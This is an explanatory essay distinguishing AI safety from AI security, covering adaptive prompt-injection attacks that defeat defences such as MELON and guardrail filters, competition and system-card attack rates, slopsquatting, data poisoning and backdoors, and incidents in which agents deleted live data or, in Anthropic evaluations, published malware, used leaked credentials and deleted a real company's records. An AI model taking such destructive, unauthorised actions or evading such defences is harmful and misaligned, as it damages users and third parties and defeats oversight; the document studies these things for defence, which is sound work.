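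Capability problems and safety problems overlap because the first term describes why something went wrong and the second describes the harm. A wrong birthday in a casual conversation is only a capability problem, but an invented legal citation is both. It is a capability problem because the model did not have the right case and failed to indicate this, and a safety problem because a client's case may depend on the citation. Voss mentions a court that imposed more than $110,000 in sanctions on lawyers who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. The lawyers were also at fault for not checking, but nobody had attacked the model.

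Hallucination is a little awkward to class as a capability problem, because the usual tests reward it. Kalai and colleagues compare two models with the same knowledge, one that admits when it is uncertain and one that always guesses. The guessing model scores higher on most tests, so a developer who judges capability by those scores would choose the model that hallucinates more. Hallucination is a capability problem only if recognising the limits of its knowledge counts as a capability a model should have.

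Arithmetic errors are always capability problems and sometimes also safety problems, as with the child's medicine. Bias is mainly a safety problem. It is also a capability problem when a system makes more mistakes about a group because it had too few examples of that group. However, a model that repeats a common stereotype may be reproducing its training text very accurately. Lin and colleagues give the example of a medical system that is secure against data breaches but unsafe because of its biases.

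### Four tests

Four questions help to separate these failures from attacks such as the stranger's email to Alice.

| | Invented citation | Wrong sum | Biased shortlist | Stranger's email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an adversary? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Would the failure occur without one? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does the average or the worst case matter? | Mostly the average | Mostly the average | The average for each group | The worst case |
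| Is the remedy greater accuracy or a firmer boundary? | Accuracy, including admitting ignorance | Accuracy, often with a calculator | Accuracy in part, and fairer data | A firmer boundary |

For a failure to count as a security failure, an adversary must cause it, not just be present. If a hostile user asks for a sum and gets the wrong answer, any other user could have got it too. Asking whether the failure would occur without an adversary is therefore more informative than asking whether one was present.

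A model's average accuracy is a good guide when people choose their questions for ordinary reasons, but a hospital, for example, also has to worry about rare errors. Kelly and colleagues give credit only when a model is right on every run, but they ask the same questions each time. An attacker would change the question after every failure and keep using one that worked.

Classifying failures by their remedy works well for MathGPT. A more accurate model would still have revealed the secret key, so the site needed a boundary to protect the key. That kind of boundary would not stop a model from inventing a court case.

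Asking whether a failure involves an attacker is less useful for agents. Rescorla recommends limiting the damage an agent can do even when there is no attacker. If an assistant has no way to delete mail, it cannot delete any by mistake or on a stranger's orders. Stricter limits on what an agent can do can therefore fix safety problems as well as security ones.

### Accidental loss, unknown intent and equal harm

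In traditional information security, a failure does not always require an adversary. Security staff keep backups in case of fire as well as theft, and an employee who accidentally emails a customer list to the wrong person has caused a loss of confidentiality.

Information security protects particular assets against accidental disclosure, alteration or loss. It has never covered every wrong answer a program produces, so hallucination is not in itself a security failure. A wrong formula in a spreadsheet may ruin a budget without anyone having lost, leaked or tampered with the data. Likewise, when a model invents a court case, the real court records remain intact and available.

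A chatbot that accidentally shows one customer another customer's records is harder to classify. Many security teams would treat this as a security incident, but under the narrow definition it is a safety problem. Lin and colleagues would also call it a safety problem, since they class even accidental damage to a message as a safety concern. They do so because accidents and attacks call for different protection. People who use the narrow definition can give the same reason, but they should make clear that they are departing from older usage.

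Another objection is that nobody can observe intent directly. A system that receives only prompts may be unable to distinguish an attacker from an ordinary user, as with Victor and Nadia. If the classification depends on intent, it seems to depend on something the developer cannot know.

Developers don't need to know anyone's intent to decide what to defend against. MathGPT had a serious weakness even though Stumpp meant no harm. The premise can therefore refer to weaknesses that an adversary could exploit by choosing inputs, whoever discovers them. Intent still matters when counting incidents. A company that finds a strange prompt in its records may never learn whether it came from an attacker or a confused customer, so its statistics on attacks and accidents will include some guesses.

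An ordinary failure and an attack may also cause the same harm. If Alice's assistant sends her savings to the wrong account, she loses the money whether it misread a number or followed a stranger's instructions. This is a good reason not to treat safety problems as less serious than security problems, and Alice's claim to compensation should not depend on how the failure is classified.

People trying to prevent a loss need to know whether an error or an attack caused it. Suppose a payment assistant misreads one account number in 100,000. In a million payments, about ten will go to the wrong accounts, and some of the recipients may return the money. An attacker who finds invoice wording that redirects the payment every time can put it on thousands of invoices and collect all the money. Making the assistant read account numbers more accurately would prevent the accidents but might not stop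 the attack.

Lin and colleagues note that aggressive training against attacks may make a model less accurate or less fair on harmless inputs from ordinary users. A developer who counted successful attacks and ordinary errors in one total might not notice that reducing one had increased the other.

### Attacks and random noise

The most technical objection is that attacks and ordinary errors may have the same source. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) compares the mistakes image classifiers make on pictures with random noise with those they make on pictures an attacker has slightly altered.

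For a linear classifier, one can calculate either weakness from the other. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise added to each value in a picture, and let *μ* be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. The distance *d* from the original picture to the nearest error is

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Φ⁻¹(*μ*) is the point on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the average, with a share *μ* of the area under the curve to its left. For a share of 1%, it is about −2.33. With *σ* = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is therefore 0.23 away. Noise of this strength moves a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, a distance of about 5.54. So if 1% of these large random changes cause an error, some change more than 20 times smaller will also cause one. In the earlier linear example, random changes almost never flipped the label, and they would have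 to be about nine times as large to flip it 1% of the time.

Neural networks are not linear, but Ford and colleagues found that the networks they tested came close to the formula. They also applied a theorem that holds for every classifier. If a classifier gets a share *μ* of noisy pictures wrong, and *μ* is below one half, at least half of the noisy pictures lie within the distance *d* of an error. Training against attacks made the networks better at handling noise, and training on strong noise gave some protection against attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues had found almost no such protection, but they used noise no larger than the attack's changes to the picture.

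Networks that resisted attacks did not always handle ordinary distortions better. On pictures with severely reduced contrast, a network trained against attacks was right 55% of the time, compared with 85% for an ordinary network. It also did worse on foggy pictures. Another network, trained against attacks on handwritten digits, resisted small changes but did not get better at handling noise.

Errors on ordinary, noise-free pictures are less like adversarial ones. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) studied both in a controlled visual task with almost unlimited training data. Ordinary errors were mostly close to the true border between two categories, where people also find the pictures difficult. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When the attacker could use only pictures of the kind the task normally produces,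 adversarial errors fell by 90%. Training with noise had a similar effect, which partly supports Ford and colleagues.

These results suggest that attacks and accidents can involve the same weaknesses in a model. But the argument for classing them separately still holds, because it depends on who causes the failure. The results also come from image classifiers and apply less clearly to prompt injection, in which a model may understand a stranger's instruction and carry it out correctly.

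Ford and colleagues conclude that researchers can use random noise as a quick first check on a proposed defence, which fits the narrow definition. A classifier that makes mistakes under random noise is not yet secure, and all the failed defences they examined had also failed to improve performance under noise.

But the formula for *d* shows that passing such a check is not enough. Suppose engineers reduce a linear classifier's error rate from 1% to one in a million, with noise held at *σ* = 0.1. Users would see 10,000 times fewer accidental errors, but the distance to the nearest error would rise only from 0.23 to 0.48, so an attacker would need a change only about twice as large.

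## Whether more capable models resist attack better

Models make fewer arithmetic errors as they improve. If successful attacks became rarer at the same pace, developers would have little practical reason to treat security as a separate problem. But if a more capable model can be just as easy to attack as a weaker one, they have to measure security and work on it separately.

### What an attack success rate measures

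An attack success rate can be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of goals the attacker reaches, and the two can differ greatly. If an attacker makes 200 attempts at each of 40 goals and succeeds exactly once on 30 of them, the rate is 75% by goals but about 0.4% by attempts.

The figure also depends on the attacker, the number of attempts allowed, the goal and the judge. For example, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports that 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in a public competition. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that very strong attacks used by the security company Gray Swan succeeded against the same model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

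Attack success rates depend partly on how hard the attacker's goal is. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test in which the injected text must extract private information from conversations the attacker has never seen. That is harder than making the model misbehave in any way, so a low success rate on Google's test would be weaker evidence of resistance than the same rate on an easier test.

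Judges can disagree about whether an output counts as a successful jailbreak. When a researcher reported a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied that the model had not written some of the outputs and that the others contained only general information from public sources, according to SecurityWeek. Some of those outputs might still count as successes under Wei and colleagues' definition, which requires only an on-topic answer.

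### One success in a hundred attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With *p* at 1% and *k* at 100, this gives the 63% in the earlier example. To keep the attacker's chance of success over 100 attempts to 1%, a developer would have to reduce *p* to about 0.01%.

The same calculation applies to ordinary mistakes. A model that gets 1% of questions wrong has a 63% chance of making at least one error in 100 questions. But the user still gets about 99 right answers, and the error may concern something trivial. An attacker needs only one success, loses little from the failed attempts, and chooses the target, such as a payment.

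The attacker can also reuse text that worked. If it works half the time when repeated, about 500 of 1,000 similar assistants that receive it will follow it. By comparison, only about ten of 1,000 users who each ask the model one ordinary question will get a wrong answer.

Real attempts are not independent, however. At 4.7% per attempt, the formula gives a 38% chance of success after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, while Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63% for Opus 4.5. This is probably because some scenarios are much harder than others, so many later attempts go into scenarios where earlier ones failed. The formula can therefore overstate the risk from repeated attempts, though a test with a fixed list of attacks can understate it because a real attacker learns from each failure.

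### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference it makes when attackers adapt to a defence. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Schulhoff, who helped organise the part with human attackers. They attacked 12 defences. The original tests of these defences had mostly used fixed lists of attacks or weak automated attacks, and most had found attack success rates near zero.

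The new attacks all repeated the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores how well each one works, keeps the best and uses them to write new ones. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

- A gradient method changed the text token by token, like Zou and colleagues' search in 2023. Nasr and colleagues consider such methods unreliable for text and used one against only a single defence.
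- In reinforcement learning, a language model wrote an attack, saw the response and its score, and tried again for five rounds. Training then adjusted the attacking model's weights in favour of whatever had scored well.
- In the search method, a language model rewrote promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries to the target in each scenario.
- More than 500 people took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

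Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One defence, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following it. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used this defence, a standard attack succeeded 21% of the time and an adaptive attack 95%. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, failed on every harmful request in a standard test set.

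The MELON defence runs an agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless summarising task the second time. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON flags it, because the call probably came from injected text. The search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about this check, and 95% when the attacker knew how MELON worked, because it then found texts whose instructions took effect only in the first run.

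People and the search method both attacked the same 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people because it counts up to several hundred of them as one attacker and gives the search only one run. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Skilled people were still worth having as testers in 2025, but their lead over the search was smaller than the gap between 100% and 69%.

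Automated attackers can also score well without exposing a real weakness in a defence. In one case, the attacking model learned to repeat a target phrase many times. This makes almost any model likely to echo the phrase, so its success was not evidence about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

The researchers gave attackers large computing budgets because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, so their results do not estimate how often an ordinary criminal would succeed. They left out CaMeL and similar designs that fix the plan before the agent reads untrusted text, because most of the chosen attacks could not have worked against these designs.

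### Filters around the model

Four of the 12 defences were guardrail filters, which check a model's inputs or outputs for attacks. Companies like them because they can add one without changing the model. Nasr and colleagues tested them on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which an agent reads injected text. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the results were:

| Filter | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search |
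|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack and did best against the search, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. PromptGuard had little effect on ordinary tasks but also gave little protection. Many successful injections read like ordinary office notes, such as a company policy on calendar changes. A filter strict enough to block them would also block a lot of genuine mail.

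Filters against misuse can also lower a model's performance. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has more safeguards. paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its safeguards against cyberattacks interfered with harmless tasks.

Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. A company that faces mostly copied attacks may reasonably buy one, as long as it doesn't then give the agent access it would otherwise have withheld.

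### Public competitions

*The Attacker Moves Second* mainly tested defences, but two other competitions compared models. In one, held in 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 leading models, working as agents, to break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that more than 62,000 attempts succeeded, about 3.4% of the total, and that every model eventually failed on every type of target behaviour.

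The organisers then reran a selected set of attacks. With one attempt per behaviour, the attacks produced 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model, and with ten attempts they produced nearly all of them on most models. They also worked on models outside the competition. Someone who starts with a collection of proven attacks is therefore far more dangerous than the average contestant.

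The 2026 competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe tested only indirect prompt injection. Its 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2% of the time. At least one attack succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked on 21 of the 41 target behaviours and on models from several developers.

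The tasks, models and contestants differed between the two competitions, so the similar averages, 3.4% and 3.2%, do not show that security stood still. The 17-fold gap between two models in the same competition is more informative. Google DeepMind (2025) had already fine-tuned Gemini on automatically generated injections and reported that fewer attacks succeeded afterwards, so the gap cannot be due to a complete lack of effort at Google.

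### What the AI companies report

Companies usually publish a system card with each new model, reporting the results of its safety tests. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, from September 2026, includes results on Gray Swan's benchmark of 1,804 attacks. Gray Swan chose attacks from its competitions that had worked on many models. With 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 4.8% against Claude Opus 5 and 6.5% against the older Fable 5. The most resistant model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

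These results suggest rapid progress, but they come from a fixed set of attacks. The same card also reports tests on coding tasks using Shade, an attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. In the table below, the models reasoned before acting, and the filters check tool call results for injected instructions.

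| Model | Successful attempts, no filter | Scenarios broken, no filter | Successful attempts, with filter | Scenarios broken, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1, the best model on the fixed benchmark, did much worse against Shade than Opus 5 did. On the benchmark's coding tasks, 15 fixed attacks had only a 0.3% chance of beating Fable 5.1, but Shade broke it in 31 of 40 coding scenarios. Sonnet 5 was the most resistant model, although Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 describes it as less capable than the company's Opus and Mythos classes.

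Factors other than capability may also affect the results in the table. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity or biology, the older Opus 4.8 may answer instead, so Fable's results mix two models. Shade had also practised on earlier Claude models, so its attacks may have worked better on some of their successors than on others. Still, Sonnet 5's large lead would be unexpected if resistance simply rose with capability.

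The filters helped every model in the table and cut Fable 5.1's rate of successful attempts by more than three-quarters. But Gray Swan ran Shade unchanged on the new models. An attacker who could practise against the filters might do better, as the adaptive attackers did in Nasr and colleagues' tests.

Earlier cards show uneven progress. In a February 2026 coding test, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attack attempts, but when it controlled a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. According to VentureBeat, the success rate rose to 78.6% over 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards. A later VentureBeat article reports that a newer Claude model resisted attacks less well than Opus 4.7 in coding. In browser tests, an adaptive attacker succeeded in 31.5% of attempts before safeguards were applied.

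Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, set a record on Gray Swan's benchmark, but Anthropic found that it scored between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, a model released in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. However, in tests without the usual extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused openly malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

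OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, an automated attacker it trained through self-play. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time. Indirect injections succeeded far more often, at 3.77% for Sol and 3.32% and 2.94% for the related models Terra and Luna. In September 2026, OpenAI described the newer GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than Sol and credited new safety training methods.

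Google has published less. It promised stronger resistance to prompt injection in its launch materials for Gemini 3 but gave no figure, according to the same VentureBeat article that covers the browser tests. Even if it had given one, a buyer could not rank the three companies by their own numbers, because each uses different attackers and tasks.

### Size, capability and reasoning time

Developers usually make newer models more capable and also train them against more attacks, so a fall in successful attacks from one year to the next does not show which change was responsible. Comparing models by size helps a little, since larger models are usually more capable.

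*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models and found a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and jailbreak success. A value of −1 would mean a larger model always resisted jailbreaks better than a smaller one. With only seven models, a correlation at least this strong would appear about 12% of the time even if size made no difference, so this is weak evidence that size helps. There were also clear exceptions. Jailbreaks worked 62.0% of the time on a Mistral model with 7 billion weights, but only 30.8% on a Llama model with 3 billion.

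Other studies found the opposite trend. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) used Zou and colleagues' automated attack, which succeeded 33% of the time on a model with 1.5 billion weights and 55% of the time on one with 32 billion. The paper suggests that safety training had not kept up with model size, since resistance declined less in GPT models.

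*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three sizes of a reward model, which developers use to grade answers during training. Inserting irrelevant or misleading sentences fooled the larger versions more often, but the middle-sized version was the most robust on most measures.

The best evidence on the other side is *Bigger Is Safer* (2026), which tested 21 models on prompts containing worked examples, some of them deliberately mislabeled. Among models that could do the task at all, those with greater capacity tolerated more wrong labels. Models below about 70% accuracy on clean examples tolerated almost none. Some capability is clearly necessary, since a model that fails at a task without an attacker can hardly succeed with one. But learning from partly mislabeled examples is quite different from ignoring a well-phrased order in an email, and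 a model could improve at one without improving at the other.

Nasr and colleagues' results allow a more direct comparison, and they show that two models can be about equally capable at the same tasks but differ a great deal in how hard they are to attack. Without any added defence, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks and GPT-5 Mini completed 72%. The adaptive search succeeded against Gemini in every scenario, typically after 13 queries. It succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in 75% of scenarios, typically after 58 queries.

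Longer reasoning has no consistent effect either. In one of the human challenges, 28.8% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded with reasoning off and 10.7% with it on. In another, the success rate was higher with reasoning on, at 12.8% compared with 2.9%. These figures depend partly on which contestants attacked which version, but Anthropic's tests with Shade also gave mixed results. Without filters, reasoning lowered the attack success rate for Opus 5 from 3.61% to 2.68% and raised it for Sonnet 5 from 0.15% to 0.3%.

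Attacks can target a model's reasoning. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) inserted a harmful question and a short jailbreak into models' reasoning while they answered a harmless question. The smallest model in each family resisted best. Most attackers cannot write directly into a model's reasoning, but Ye and colleagues put fake reasoning in ordinary prompts, which worked for a related reason.

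### Lower averages and the worst case

The case for optimism does not depend on greater capability being the cause of the improvement. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 6.5% for Fable 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1 within a few months, and OpenAI reports gains against jailbreaks. Such gains protect people, because the stranger who emails Alice may have only a few attempts before someone notices, and may not know what her assistant can do or see how it responds. Anthropic makes this point about Shade, which had 200 attempts at scenarios it had already practised on.

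But a model with a better average is not necessarily secure against an attacker who can keep trying. Attackers can practise on the same product from their own account, where nobody else will notice the failures, and then target other people with the text that worked. Anthropic warns that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. Contestants eventually broke every model in both competitions, and Rando and colleagues argue that the worst case has barely improved.

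A model may be vulnerable even if testing finds no successful attacks. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can at best fail to break a defence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

On present evidence, resistance to attack has improved, but not in step with capability, and much of the improvement probably comes from training and filters aimed at attacks. That supports measuring security separately from capability. Firmer evidence would come from training a weak and a strong model against the same attacks, then letting an adaptive attacker practise on each. If the strong model were consistently harder to break, that would suggest capability contributes more to resistance than it now appears to.

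## Cases that cross the line

In a test, the organisers know which inputs came from an attacker, so they can count attacks and ordinary errors separately. Real incidents are harder to sort. Sometimes an attacker exploits a mistake the model would have made anyway, or an agent does the kind of damage an attacker would want when nobody is attacking it. In 2026, several models broke into real companies' systems that nobody had meant them to touch.

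### Invented software packages

Programmers build much of their software from packages, bundles of ready-made code that they download from public registries. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone can publish on either one, and installing a package can run whatever code its publisher put in it.

Models that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code from 16 models. On average, commercial models invented at least 5.2% of the packages they named, and open-source models 21.7%. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

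Normally, when a model recommends a software package that doesn't exist, the installation fails and the programmer has to look for another. But an attacker can ask the same models similar questions, note which package names they invent, and publish malware under those names. The next programmer who follows the model's advice installs the malware. Security researchers call this slopsquatting, after typosquatting, the older trick of registering misspelled versions of popular names. The attack works only if models invent the same names repeatedly, and they often do. TechRadar's *"Slopsquatting" attacks are using AI-hallucinated names resembling popular libraries to spread malware* quotes a finding that 58% of invented names came up more than once in ten runs.

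In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The models invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the software packages they mentioned, about the same rate as commercial models in 2024. All five had 104 invented names in common. The registries block some of these names, but a single free upload under one of the others could reach customers of four AI companies. Companies have since released stronger models, and Churilov did not test agents that can look a name up before using it.

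Looking up a package name helps only until an attacker registers it, because the check then passes. Bob's checksum had the same weakness against Eve.

It is harder to establish whether criminals already choose names this way. In early 2024 the researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending a nonexistent package called huggingface-cli, and published an empty package under that name. Durnas, in *What is Slopsquatting?*, reports that people downloaded it more than 30,000 times in three months, and that Alibaba had copied the wrong installation command into its public documentation. Durnas also describes a malicious package called unused-imports, which was still getting 233 downloads a week in early February 2026. A model might suggest it in place of the genuine eslint-plugin-unused-imports, but Durnas, whose employer sells protection against such packages, concedes that nobody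 can prove why the attacker picked the name.

The same doubt applies to a much larger campaign in August 2026, when an attacker published more than 700 malicious npm packages within 48 hours. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* calls the campaign slopsquatting in its title, but its text says only that the names "appear" to be slopsquatted or randomly generated misspellings.

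Churilov checked 2,282 invented package names after about six months. People had registered 25 of them, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Some of the others may belong to researchers or defenders who wanted to keep attackers out. The list of 104 shared names had been public by mistake for most of that time, yet people registered only one of them, about the same rate as for unpublished names. The study was too small to detect anything but a large effect of publication. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

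Malware turns up under names that models invent, but the attackers' reasons for choosing those names may stay unknown. Of the 104 shared names, 54 are one character away from a real package's name. Malware under such a name would reach people who mistype the real name as well as people who install a package whose name a model invented.

Inventing a package name is a capability problem, with much the same causes as inventing a birthday. The adversary never sends the victim's model a prompt or changes its training data. Since nobody makes the model misbehave, ordinary slopsquatting falls outside the narrow definition of AI security and belongs to conventional software security, where misleading package names are an old problem.

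That classification is consistent, but it could leave no team responsible for the problem. A team that measures attack success rates would not count it, because nobody attacked the model. A team responsible for accuracy might tolerate an error rate of 4%, because a missing package usually causes only an error message. The danger comes from an ordinary error combined with an attacker who exploits it, and reducing such errors is one of the best defences.

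Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, demonstrated a variant that does fit the narrow definition. People often ask a coding agent to fetch a project from GitHub, a site for sharing code, and give only the project's name. The full address also contains the owner's name, which the model may guess wrongly. The researchers registered addresses that models tended to guess and put hostile instructions there. In one set of 20 attempts, Google's Gemini CLI fetched the planted project ten times and carried out the instructions in four of those ten:

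$$\frac{10}{20}\times\frac{4}{10}=\frac{4}{20}=20\%$$

The first fraction measures a capability problem and the second measures prompt injection. Halving either would halve the success rate, so the developer could defend against this attack by improving the model's knowledge of addresses or its resistance to planted instructions. Another agent, Windsurf, fetched the planted project all 20 times and carried out the instructions 13 times. These were researchers' demonstrations with small samples, and they don't show how often criminals use the method.

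### Agents that destroy data

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor who had told it to make no changes without permission. Rescorla mentions a similar case in which an agent tried to delete all the messages of a Meta employee who worked on AI safety and alignment. Neither case involved an adversary. Both are safety problems under the narrow definition, caused by a capability problem if the agent lost track of what its user wanted.

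In the same month as Lemkin's loss, an attacker got a hostile prompt into the official code of Amazon Q, an AI assistant that programmers install in their code editor. The prompt told the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon sent the prompt to customers in a regular update, then withdrew that version and reported that a syntax error had kept the malicious code from running.

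The Amazon case is a security failure because someone deliberately tried to make the assistant harm its users. That attack apparently destroyed nothing, whereas the other agent destroyed a database without any attacker involved. The safety problem was more serious here, so security failures are not automatically worse than safety problems.

Amazon Q is also an awkward example of prompt injection. The hostile text came from someone with no right to give orders, but it reached the model through Amazon's own software, a normal source of legitimate instructions. A model that never followed instructions in web pages or emails might still have followed it. Amazon's protection of its code had failed before the model read anything. Training the model to resist injections would therefore have been a poor fix, although training it to ask before deleting things might have helped.

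Backups and stricter limits on the agent's tools would reduce the loss in all three cases, with or without an attacker. A company that assigns safety and security to separate teams has to make one of them responsible for what the agent may delete.

The distinction matters more after an incident. Amazon had to find out how the attacker got in and close that route, because the same person could have returned with a prompt that worked. Lemkin's case involved no intruder, so Replit needed to make the agent more reliable and keep it away from live data.

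### Jokes, poisoned data and Tay

In 2024 Google's AI Overviews, which places an AI-written summary above search results, advised people to use glue to stop cheese from sliding off pizza. The advice came from an old joke on Reddit, whose writer wanted to amuse other people and could not have had Google's system in mind. Rescorla classes this, along with a suggestion to eat rocks, as a nonmalicious error. It is a capability problem because the system failed to recognise a joke, and a safety problem if anyone follows the advice.

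Data poisoning, which Huang and colleagues used against the SpamBayes filter, is the deliberate corruption of training data. The University of Edinburgh's teaching slides *Security, Privacy & Safety of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) list three methods: changing the labels on genuine training examples, adding new examples with wrong labels, and adding examples in which both the content and the label are false. Random wrong labels make a model worse in general, but carefully chosen ones can create a particular failure. A "backdoor", for example, is a mistake that the model makes only when it encounters a chosen signal, such as a yellow sticker in a picture.

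The slides present unintentional pollution and intentional attack side by side, with the glue advice as an illustration. The comparison is useful but not exact. AI Overviews summarises pages it finds when someone searches, so the joke probably reached the model through its context, not its training. The closest deliberate equivalent would be a false page published for search systems to find. Whether that is prompt injection depends on the definition. The page contains no instruction for the model to obey, but it could still make the answer serve the attacker's purpose and defeat the user's, which is enough to meet Damianakis and Psounis's definition.

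The same sentence about glue could therefore be an accident or an attack, depending on why its author wrote it. Google would want its system to judge sources better in either case. But a system trained to spot jokes would handle the accidental case and might still fail against an attacker, who would write the false advice in the serious style of a cookbook.

Poisoning fits the general wording of the narrow definition but is missing from Schulhoff's list. This omission matters when an attack has two stages. Someone might plant a backdoor during training and trigger it with a prompt a year later. A team that studied only prompts would find an apparently meaningless phrase that worked for no visible reason.

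The attack on Microsoft's chatbot Tay produced what looked like an ordinary bias problem. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users deliberately got it to post racist and other abusive messages. The lesson in the Edinburgh slides is that people can manipulate a system that learns from the internet as it runs. Learning explains only some of the messages, because users also got Tay to repeat their words, which doesn't require any learning.

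The narrow definition puts bias under safety, but Tay belongs under security because its users were adversaries and most of the abuse would not have appeared without them. A later chatbot, Grok, produced similar output when, according to Rescorla, an attempt to make it less "woke" led it to call itself "MechaHitler". Rescorla treats this as fine-tuning that went too far, with no malicious user, so it belongs under safety. Sorting failures by what the chatbot wrote would group the two cases, even though Grok needed different training rather than the protection from users that Tay needed.

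Calling Tay a security failure has a drawback too, because it can make Microsoft look like a mere victim. The company had let strangers influence what a public chatbot posted, and it could easily have foreseen that some would abuse this.

### The model as intruder

Anthropic gives its models hacking exercises before release to find out what they can do. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three exercises in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left a connection open. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth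 case and published a much longer assessment.

Anthropic is most concerned about the conduct of Claude Mythos 5. In its exercise, the model found a document with instructions for the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. It decided to publish malware under that name and wait for the company to install it. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and thought it needed a phone number to get the email address. It tried and failed to get money for a phone number, but eventually found an email provider that PyPI accepted.

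PyPI removed the package within about an hour, but by then 15 outside systems had installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that routinely examine new packages. One company's scanner leaked its access credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's database. The attack was much like slopsquatting with a model as the attacker, except that the name of the missing package came from a document in the exercise rather than a hallucination.

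Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In its written reasoning, it acknowledged that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, then downloaded user data and deleted records. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Stopping may have been luck, since the model usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran parts of the exercise. The fourth case, which Anthropic has examined less closely, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

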